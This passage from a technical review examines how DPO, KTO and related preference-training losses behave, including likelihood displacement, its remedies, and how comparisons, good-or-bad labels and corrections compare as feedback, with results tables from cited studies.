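With m = 0, this is exactly the CRINGE loss. FTPO averages it over the alternatives and gives each one a weight that drops to zero once its lead reaches m. Two further terms keep the logits close to their original values, with a stricter penalty on the rest of the vocabulary than on the tokens involved. FTPO thus addresses both problems with minimising log p, because it stops increasing a lead that has reached m and limits changes to unlabelled tokens.

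Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on identical data, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused phrases. FTPO removed 83–92% of them and kept writing quality, as graded by GPT-5, within 1% of the original model's. DPO removed 80–82% and lowered the quality score by 6 to 15 points out of 100. FTPO also preserved more of the model's vocabulary variety. Paech and colleagues ran DPO only with β = 0.1, so trying other values might have narrowed the gap. They also note that DPO is known to sometimes lower the probability of preferred responses as well. Still, the result suggests that when the problem is a particular word or phrase, a signal that marks the exact token does less damage than one that rejects the whole response.

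Because the push of unlikelihood training and CRINGE fades as a bad response becomes less likely, a bad example teaches the model something only if the model might have produced it. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) similarly reports that plausible but wrong answers were much more effective than other negative examples. During a critical phase of training, each extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Developers therefore have a reason to collect bad examples from the current model, as Adolphs and colleagues did in their second round, because these are mistakes it is likely to make.

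## Why can training against a rejected response also make the preferred one less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.7 if the preferred response gains 2 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 5, but also if the preferred response loses 3 and the rejected one loses 10. In the second case, the policy has become about twenty times less likely to write the preferred response. Because probabilities sum to 1, other responses, which nobody compared, have become more likely.

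*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Many teams have seen this. For example, *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses on held-out test data.

### How a push on one response moves another

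The preferred response can become less likely, even though the gradient of the DPO loss pushes it up, because tokens share the model's weights. If each token's logit could move independently, a DPO step on a one-token answer would always make the preferred token more likely. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and stores another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit measures how well its vector lines up with the hidden vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's, which changes the logit of every token.

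Suppose each token's vector has only two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1). A step of half that length lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. Starting probabilities of 0.80 for "No", 0.15 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes" become 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30. A second step of the same size raises "Yes" to 0.77. Each step widens the margin between "No" and "Never", as DPO requires, but "Never" has a larger negation component than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model away from "No".

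Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
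| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

Displacement occurs even with one prompt and one-token answers, so it doesn't require a large dataset or long responses. Earlier researchers had blamed it on limited model capacity or on interference between many training examples.

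For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let H₊ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2$$

where the first term measures how well the two sums line up and the second is the squared length of H₊. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring group, they became more likely.

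When Razin and colleagues ranked the same data by edit distance, the ranking did not predict which pairs caused displacement. Arka Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, had suggested that displacement comes from pairs that differ by only a few edits. High CHES scores were more common when the rejected response was longer than the preferred one, because a longer response adds more vectors to its sum.

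### Where the lost probability goes

The responses that gain probability are harder to identify in open-ended dialogue. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Nearly all of them fell, including those of rewordings of the preferred response. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred responses. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

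Pushing down a token that is already unlikely mainly raises the probability of the most likely token, so the preferred response can lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it has the same cause as the instability of minimising log p. DPO's weight reduces the push as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, but before then an unlikely rejected response can still be pushed down strongly. Off-policy pairs are therefore riskier, because the current model might never have written either response. The tokens that gain probability reinforce the model's existing habits and do not necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

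The KL penalty should keep the policy near the reference model, but the DPO loss enforces it only weakly. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proved that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under that objective gives every response in the dataset, preferred or rejected, at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability. A real training run may never reach that policy.

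*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that some fall is inevitable. Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses before DPO, so these resemble typical output of the reference model. For responses drawn at random from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

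which is never positive. Any change to the policy therefore makes the reference model's typical responses less likely on average. "Inevitable" is too strong, however, because preferred responses are not random draws. A judge selected them, and the low-scoring pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment show that they can gain probability.

### When the fall is harmless and when it does damage

Likelihood displacement is harmless if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one. When Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, other spellings of the same answer became more likely, so a user would hardly have noticed. Open questions in a chat have many good answers, so the model doesn't need to reproduce a particular one. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, which suggests that displacement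 is often harmless for that kind of task.

A drop in the preferred response's probability can be a correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises the probability of a response that wins comparisons more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A decent answer should therefore lose some probability if its implicit reward is too high.

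The clearest damage is in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses. A judge model preferred refusals to answers that complied, and a reward model broke ties. More than 70% of the resulting pairs contained two refusals. After training, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The training had no other goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. As in the "No" and "Never" example, making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, which increased the probability of compliance.

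Mathematics is another risk, because few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why several studies found that DPO made models worse at reasoning. But in *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), ordinary DPO training on UltraFeedback raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 49.2% to 55.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 82.2% to 84.5% for Qwen3 8B.

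Longer training can make the preferred response even less likely. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Its win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The log-probability of the preferred summaries also kept falling over this period. Over-training could have caused both declines, so this doesn't prove that displacement made the summaries worse.

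### Raising the preferred response directly

The most direct remedy adds a term that rewards the probability of the preferred response itself. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred response. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged per token. They set α = 1 and β = 0.1.

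Pang and colleagues ran their experiment on mathematical reasoning rather than chat. Llama-2-70B-Chat generated 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Solutions with the correct final answer became preferred responses, and the others became rejected ones. The researchers then compared several ways of training on the first round's data.

| Training on the first round's data | GSM8K accuracy |
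|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and running SFT before DPO did not produce the same gain. DPO alone made the preferred solutions less likely, while SFT alone made both correct and wrong solutions more likely. Only the combination made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The size of the benefit may not carry over to dialogue, where many answers are acceptable and a judge's preference is less reliable than checking the final number.

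DPO-Positive uses a penalty that applies only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. It subtracts the following from the margin:

$$\beta\lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

In the opening example, nothing changes when the preferred response gains 2. When it loses 3 and the rejected one loses 10, setting λ = 5 changes the margin from 0.7 to 0.1 × (7 − 15) = −0.8 and raises the loss from 0.40 to 1.17. The policy can no longer achieve a low loss by making both responses less likely in this way.

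### Changing the pairs or softening the push

Another option is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a likelihood term while training on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but filtering produced more refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. The discarded pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers, so simply keeping pairs with one of each might give much of the same benefit. This filter is harder to define for ordinary conversation, where responses do not fall into two clear types.

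Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on the preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After both models had gone through four passes of DPO, the model fine-tuned on both kinds of response won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% judged by Claude 3. This method suits datasets like theirs, in which the rejected response is usually still a reasonable answer, but where rejected responses are harmful, it would first teach the model to produce them.

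Several methods reduce the weight on the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's term in the margin by a factor below 1, so lowering that response's likelihood increases the margin less than raising the preferred response's does. *ACPO* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, uses an asymmetric constraint to keep the preferred response's implicit reward roughly steady while training mainly lowers the rejected response's. In ACPO's experiments, DPO-Shift only partly stopped the preferred response's decline.

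Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, divides β for each response by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. If a preferred response loses half its probability, its effective β doubles and further losses are penalised more heavily. SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model stayed at about 51% through four passes, while DPO's collapsed, but 51% is almost no improvement. After a single pass, the two methods had nearly the same length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. SquaredPO therefore seems most useful when training runs for too long.

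Another approach is to penalise the response that might otherwise gain probability. A student project at Stanford modified DPO to penalise the reference model's most likely response whenever the policy ranked a pair wrongly. The version with an unlikelihood loss won 89.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 75.9% for plain DPO. The project was small, with one 0.5-billion-parameter model and a reward model as the only judge, and it did not measure likelihood displacement. The penalty also assumes that the reference model's most likely response is bad whenever the policy misranks two other responses, which is less likely to hold for a strong model.

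### Controlling the margin without controlling the likelihood

Recent improvements to DPO do not always address displacement. For example, LSC-DPO, which Qu and colleagues published in October 2026, adjusts β during training. It lowers β when the average margin in a batch exceeds a target, which keeps the weight in DPO's gradient near 0.40. With ordinary DPO, the weight settled at 0.34 for Llama 3 8B.

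After one pass over UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 22.7% with LSC-DPO and 19.2% with DPO. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 22.1% and 17.2%. These gains exceed the standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points. But LSC-DPO controls only the margin between preferred and rejected responses, and Qu and colleagues do not report whether the preferred responses became more or less likely. A lower β also lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same margin, so preferred responses could still become less likely.

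Qu and colleagues also tested older DPO-style models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4% and its DPO version 16.3%, although DPO had improved scores on AlpacaEval 2. They did not test LSC-DPO on Arena-Hard. A better AlpacaEval score therefore does not show that a method has avoided the harm displacement can cause.

### Does the effect build up over rounds?

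When each round's policy becomes the next reference model, the margin restarts from 0. A good response whose log-probability fell by 3 in the first round can fall by another 3 in the second without any extra penalty, which would leave it about 400 times less likely than at the start. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors in one round's policy carry over in this way and may grow. DPO-Positive has the same problem if its reference model also changes, because it penalises only drops since the last change.

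The closest measurements come from repeated passes over fixed data. Pipano and colleagues tracked preferred responses that had become less likely after the first pass. In the summarisation experiment with Llama, 99.63% of these became even less likely in each of the next three passes. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figure was only 35.57%.

In each new round, unlike in a repeated pass over the same data, the model writes new responses. These are likely under the current policy, which should weaken the squeezing effect. However, two responses from the same model can be very similar, and in Razin and colleagues' experiments, refusal rates collapsed even though the models had written their own training pairs. They note that developers who train iteratively are often in the same situation, trying to improve a model that already behaves fairly well.

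In Pang and colleagues' experiment, each round's model became the reference for the next, and accuracy rose from 73.1% in the first round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three. Displacement therefore did not prevent progress when they included the likelihood term. They ran DPO without the term for only one round, so their results do not show whether the damage would have grown over more rounds. Developers could check for such growth in their own training by tracking the log-probability of a fixed set of good responses from round to round.

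## Do comparisons teach more than good-or-bad labels, corrections or written comments?

A preference pair ranks two responses but doesn't show whether either is acceptable, which is one reason DPO can make a good response less likely. Labels, corrections and written comments contain some of the information a ranking leaves out, and labels are also cheaper to collect. A fair test would use the same prompts, responses and annotators and change only the kind of feedback. Few experiments come close to this, and most convert one kind of feedback into another instead of collecting both.

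### The same preferences as pairs and as labels

Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in December 2023 on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that supplies training data and an automatic evaluation for instruction-following models. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and then trained it on human preferences for 10,000 instructions. They gave these preferences to DPO and Pairwise Cringe as pairs, and to binary CRINGE as separate labels, one good and one bad for each pair. An AI judge then compared the models' answers to 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003. The win rates below are averages over three training runs.

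| Method | Form of the feedback | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | Good and bad labels | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise Cringe, hard margin | Pairs | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | Pairs | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe, soft margin | Pairs | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Before preference training, the model won 36.7% of comparisons. In round one, training on labels therefore added 9 percentage points, and training on pairs added another 4 with DPO or 6 with the soft margin.

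The two versions of Pairwise Cringe differ in how they stop training on a pair. The hard margin applies the CRINGE loss only while the preferred response's lead in log-probability is at or below a threshold. This threshold was −10 in round one, so the model trained only on pairs where it gave the rejected response a log-probability at least 10 higher. The experiment probably used total log-probabilities, because the per-token averages used in the published code almost never differ by that much. The soft margin replaces the cutoff with a gradual gate, which also lets training reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two whole responses. The hard margin beat binary labels by only 1.9 points, and the soft margin added another 4.2. Most of the benefit of pairing therefore seems to come from contrasting whole responses, with a smaller part from stopping at a threshold.

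Binary CRINGE gave little weight to the bad labels in this experiment. Its penalty on bad responses had a weight of 0.005 in round one and 0.01 in round two, compared with 1 for imitating good responses, so the method was close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Pairwise Cringe used similar weights, but its soft gate gave rejected responses a second way to affect training. Xu and colleagues do not report a run with the penalty weight set to zero, so their results do not show how much the bad labels contributed.

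In round two, Xu and colleagues added 20,000 new prompts to the original 10,000 and trained again from the SFT model. For the new prompts, AlpacaFarm's reward model chose pairs from each model's own responses. The gains of 1.8 to 3.4 points therefore combine the effects of fresher responses, three times as many prompts and a new judge. Round two is also weaker evidence about labels, because the reward model had been trained on human comparisons.

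Xu and colleagues repeated the first round with preferences simulated by an AI. Binary CRINGE, which learns from good-or-bad labels, scored 45.6%, and Pairwise Cringe, which learns from comparisons, scored 50.6%. DPO, which also learns from comparisons, scored 46.8% in a single run by AlpacaFarm's creators. That was 1.2 points above Binary CRINGE but 3.8 below Pairwise Cringe, so the choice of loss mattered at least as much as the form of the feedback.

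### What goes wrong when a pair becomes two labels

No annotator in the AlpacaFarm experiment labelled any response good or bad. Splitting a pair means assuming that the winner is good and the loser bad, but a pair can contain two good answers or two bad ones.

Suppose annotators would accept 70% of a model's responses, and the two responses in a pair are independent. Then 49% of pairs contain two good responses, 9% contain two bad ones and 42% contain one of each. Labelling the preferred response good and the other bad produces one wrong label whenever both are good or both are bad. This happens in 58% of pairs, so 29% of all labels are wrong. Even in the best case, when annotators would accept half of the responses, a quarter of the labels are wrong. The error rate is higher when a model's responses to the same prompt are of similar quality, and can be lower when developers take the best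 and worst of many samples.

The AlpacaFarm comparison therefore probably understates the value of real labels. Converting labels into pairs requires one good and one bad response to the same prompt, so only 42% of the prompts in this example would yield a pair, and the data would contain no rankings between two good answers.

### Training on labels without pairs

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) explains mathematically why labels can do much of the work of comparisons. It treats DPO's implicit reward r̂ as the output of a classifier, which should be high for good responses and low for bad ones. In the simplest case, with one good response y_w and one bad response y_l to the same prompt, the classifier's loss is

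$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r_l) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l} + e^{\hat r_l - \hat r_w}\big)$$

The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(r̂_l − r̂_w)), which is the same expression without the two middle terms. The classifier's loss is therefore always larger, and training that brings it close to zero also brings the DPO loss close to zero.

The middle terms also make the classifier's loss depend on each response separately. In the earlier worked example, the DPO loss is 0.40 whether the preferred response's log-probability rises by 2 or falls by 3. The classifier's loss is 1.07 for the rise and 1.17 for the fall, so minimising it discourages lowering the preferred response's probability.

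Real users rarely label both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. If they mostly approve answers to easy questions and reject answers to hard ones, a classifier can separate good answers from bad using the question alone. *Binary Classifier Optimization* includes a correction for this difference between the prompts with approved answers and those with rejected ones.

The best-known method for unpaired labels is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a response y to prompt x, let r be log(π_θ/π_ref), the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training. The loss is

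$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average r of the responses the policy currently writes. A good response therefore needs a higher r than the policy's average response. Sampling new responses to calculate z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averaging r over these pairs and replacing a negative average with zero.

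The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15 when there are ten bad responses for every good one.

KTO gives little weight to examples that strongly contradict the model, whereas DPO's weight approaches its maximum for the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly. KTO's weight on a response is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when r equals z₀ and falls in both directions. With β = 0.1, this factor is 0.235 for a good response 5 above the reference point and only 0.007 for one 50 below it. The low weight limits the damage from wrong labels, including those from split pairs. However, some of these low-weight examples are correct but hard, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may learn too little from them.

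KTO does not rule out likelihood displacement either. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that setting the learning rate too high lowers the implicit rewards of both good and bad responses.

### KTO and DPO on the same data

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into good and bad labels, an assumption they call "naive", and still found KTO about as good as DPO or better for models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. To check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs, they trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-rated conversations, and measured win rates against the dataset's own good answers. DPO's win rate was 60.0% and KTO's was 65.2%. When they kept only one response per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data, KTO's win rate was still 63.1%. This shows that a model can learn as much from far fewer, unpaired examples, though the margins of error,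 almost 4 points either way, are too wide to prove that KTO is better. In another test, with Llama 7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the good responses.

Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K maths problems, varying only the loss. With 1.5 billion parameters, KTO reached 51.2% accuracy and DPO 49.1%. With 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and KTO 80.2%, although KTO had only one run at that size. Li also trained 20 DPO variants, including KTO, five times each at the smaller size, and none beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found a 13.5-point advantage for KTO on the same benchmark, but they had trained a different model on general preference data. Both results measure performance on maths problems, so they provide little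 evidence about conversation.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, used data closer to dialogue. They tested 17 algorithms in 3,500 training runs on summarisation and on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. DPO was in their top group and KTO was not. However, they collected new preferences during DPO training, so part of DPO's advantage may come from on-policy data. Their model had only 2 billion parameters, and they estimate that their AI judge was right 70% of the time.

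KTO's clearest recent advantage is in safety. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on preferences between responses to requests about cybercrime, then tested it on requests about violence. An automatic moderation tool rated 76.5% of the KTO model's responses safe, compared with 58.1% for DPO. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo on a stronger model's answers, which raised its safety score on violent requests to 95.6%. Further training with DPO cut this score to 63.1%, while further training with KTO kept it above 95%. The drop under DPO resembles the collapse in refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the responses' probabilities. They call the effect model-dependent because DPO caused no such drop in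 Llama 3.1 8B.

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because whether an answer is good depends on whether it passes its tests, not on the alternative. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) built the training data for DPO and KTO from the same pool of passing and failing answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven measures. This suggests that pairing adds little once the labels are right. Researchers working on less clear-cut qualities still split pairs into separate labels. For example, *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) turns each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example for KTO.

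The evidence does not show that models learn more from comparisons than from good-or-bad labels on the same responses. The differences are mostly a few points, and which signal does better varies with the model and the task.

### Labels, comments and corrections on the same conversations

The most direct comparison of the other forms of feedback is older. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked paid crowdworkers to complete tasks with chatbots that could search the internet, such as finding healthy recipes. The resulting dataset, FITS, contains more than 14,000 conversations. After each reply, the crowdworker:

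1. marked it as satisfactory or not;
2. wrote what was wrong with an unsatisfactory reply;
3. chose a reason from a list: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else;
4. supplied a correction to match, which was a better query, the relevant part of the results or a rewritten reply.

The conversation then continued with the correction in place, so that one bad reply did not ruin the rest.

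Xu, Ung and colleagues trained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters on each kind of feedback. BlenderBot 2 replies directly from its search results, while SeeKeR writes down the relevant knowledge before replying. The table shows the share of replies that people judged good in new conversations, and the F1 score on tasks not used in training.

| Feedback | BlenderBot 2, good replies | BlenderBot 2, F1 | SeeKeR, good replies | SeeKeR, F1 |
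|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 15.3 | 49.3% | 20.8 |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 16.8 | 51.3% | 19.7 |
| Good-or-bad labels, reranking | 36.1% | 16.3 | 53.7% | 20.9 |
| Good-or-bad labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 17.6 | 55.5% | 20.7 |
| Rewritten replies | 40.3% | 17.0 | 52.2% | 19.5 |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0% | 15.4 | 56.7% | 19.9 |
| Corrections to each step and labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 16.0 | 59.1% | 20.9 |

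Reranking uses the labels to train a reward model, which picks the best of several candidate replies, while DIRECTOR uses them to train its second output layer.

People rated both chatbots highest when they were trained on corrections to each step, but the ranking of the other signals differed between the two. Rewritten replies scored 2.5 points higher than labels for BlenderBot 2 with the better method, but 3.3 points lower for SeeKeR. Moving from rewritten replies to step corrections added 4.5 points for SeeKeR but only 1.7 for BlenderBot 2, probably because SeeKeR's modular design makes it easier to train each step on its own corrections. The ranking changes again when measured by F1: labels with DIRECTOR were best for BlenderBot 2, and every kind of written feedback on its own made SeeKeR worse.

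Crowdworkers' final ratings of whole conversations, out of five, give mixed evidence for labels. With DIRECTOR, labels barely changed the average rating, which went from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR. Adding labels to step corrections produced the highest rating for each chatbot, 3.38 for BlenderBot 2 and 3.73 for SeeKeR.

In the first batch of training data, all 38,523 chatbot replies had a label, but only 6,601 had a rewritten version. BlenderBot 2 learned more from the rewrites than from the labels, even though there were far fewer rewrites. However, training on the rewrites could also include replies that crowdworkers had marked as good.

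Written comments had a different disadvantage. Xu, Ung and colleagues trained the chatbots to predict the comments, hoping this would indirectly improve their replies, but the chatbots never used the comments to revise anything. The low rank of comments in FITS may therefore reflect the training method more than the comments themselves, and the researchers say better methods might change it. FITS also contains no comparisons between two replies, so it can't show how comparisons would have ranked.

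### Comments that guide a rewrite

Newer models can revise a response when someone points out its faults, so a comment can now produce a correction without further human work. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of feedback directly against comparisons. Annotators read two responses by Llama 3.1 8B to a demanding question about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better response. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time.

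This produced several kinds of preference pair from the same annotators' work. The results are in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the finished rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Pairs from comparisons | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against one edit | 1525 | 1435 |
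| Original against finished rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version against the next | 1634 | 1629 |

When humans judged the responses, models trained on pairs of an original and its finished rewrite scored 147 points higher than models trained on comparisons, equivalent to winning about 70% of the time. Both kinds of training used 277 pairs, so quantity does not explain the difference. Using every intermediate version increased the number of pairs to 1,303 but improved the results little.

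Fine-tuning on the rewrites alone did not help, but pairing them with the originals raised the score by more than 200 points, so the value of the correction came from the contrast between the two. A rewrite changes mostly what the annotator objected to, whereas the two responses in a comparison may differ in many irrelevant ways, and the better one may still contain faults.

This is a small study, with 40 prompts and 263 comparisons in the human evaluation. The confidence interval for the difference between training on comparisons and the best method runs from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues chose the loss separately for each kind of data. DPO worked best for comparisons, but it could make training collapse on pairs of successive versions, so for those pairs they used a variant designed for very similar responses. The comparison models started from the original Llama and the rewrite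 models from the fine-tuned version, but the two starting points had almost the same score.

Other work suggests that corrections are useful but difficult to train on. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collected human comments and edits to train a model that revises other models' responses. Because people leave most of a response untouched, a model that imitates their edits can reduce its loss by copying the original. *HelpSteer3* therefore also trained the model to prefer good edits to bad ones, which included exact copies. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) built a reward model from edits to AI-written text and used it to choose among candidate revisions. Expert writers gave the chosen revisions the best average rank in all six combinations of model and genre.

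Comments also affect what a revision improves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that when the revising model had a user's criticism, a significantly higher proportion of its changes were to substance rather than style. Preference training on its own tends to shape style, so this may be the most useful thing comments add. However, the result does not show that a model trained on the revised responses improves in the same way.

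### Information and cost

Annotators must read two responses to make a comparison, which provides at most one bit of information. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, this took 419 seconds per pair because the questions were hard and the responses long. Annotators who also highlighted passages and gave reasons took 455 seconds in total, 9% longer, and identified an average of nearly five faults per response for the model to fix. Pointing out faults adds little work once annotators have read a response carefully, but writing the corrections is much more demanding.

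The result may not hold for short, casual replies, where explaining a judgement takes longer than the few seconds needed to read the reply. A good-or-bad label has the advantage there because it requires only one model response and one click, which makes it attractive in a live product where users may not want to do more. Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that requests for detailed feedback could put off users who, unlike their crowdworkers, are not paid to respond.

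Comparisons are also fairly noisy. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, four annotators judged the same 100 items and agreed only moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for consistent preferences and KTO for noisy or contradictory ones, but the later experiments do not test this advice directly.

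Developers who pay for comparisons can avoid the worst errors of splitting pairs into good and bad labels by also asking annotators whether each response is acceptable. An annotator who has just read both responses can answer quickly, and the extra labels identify pairs where both are good or both are bad. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can train on both kinds of data together, using the pairwise loss for the comparisons and the binary loss for the labels.

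## Which matters more, the quality of the preferred response or of the rejected one?

Developers who build preference pairs from model outputs can look for a better preferred response, for example by sampling more answers or asking a stronger model, or they can choose the rejected response more carefully. For chat quality, most of the evidence favours improving the preferred response. However, training on pairs of mediocre responses can also produce a good model, and choosing rejected responses badly can lower the model's scores by several points.

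In the most systematic study, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (August 2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues analysed the preferred and rejected responses mathematically, then varied the quality of each separately.

### What DPO's optimum depends on

For a given prompt x, let π_w(y | x) be the share of preferred responses that are y, and π_l(y | x) the share of rejected responses that are y. Pan and colleagues prove that if the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

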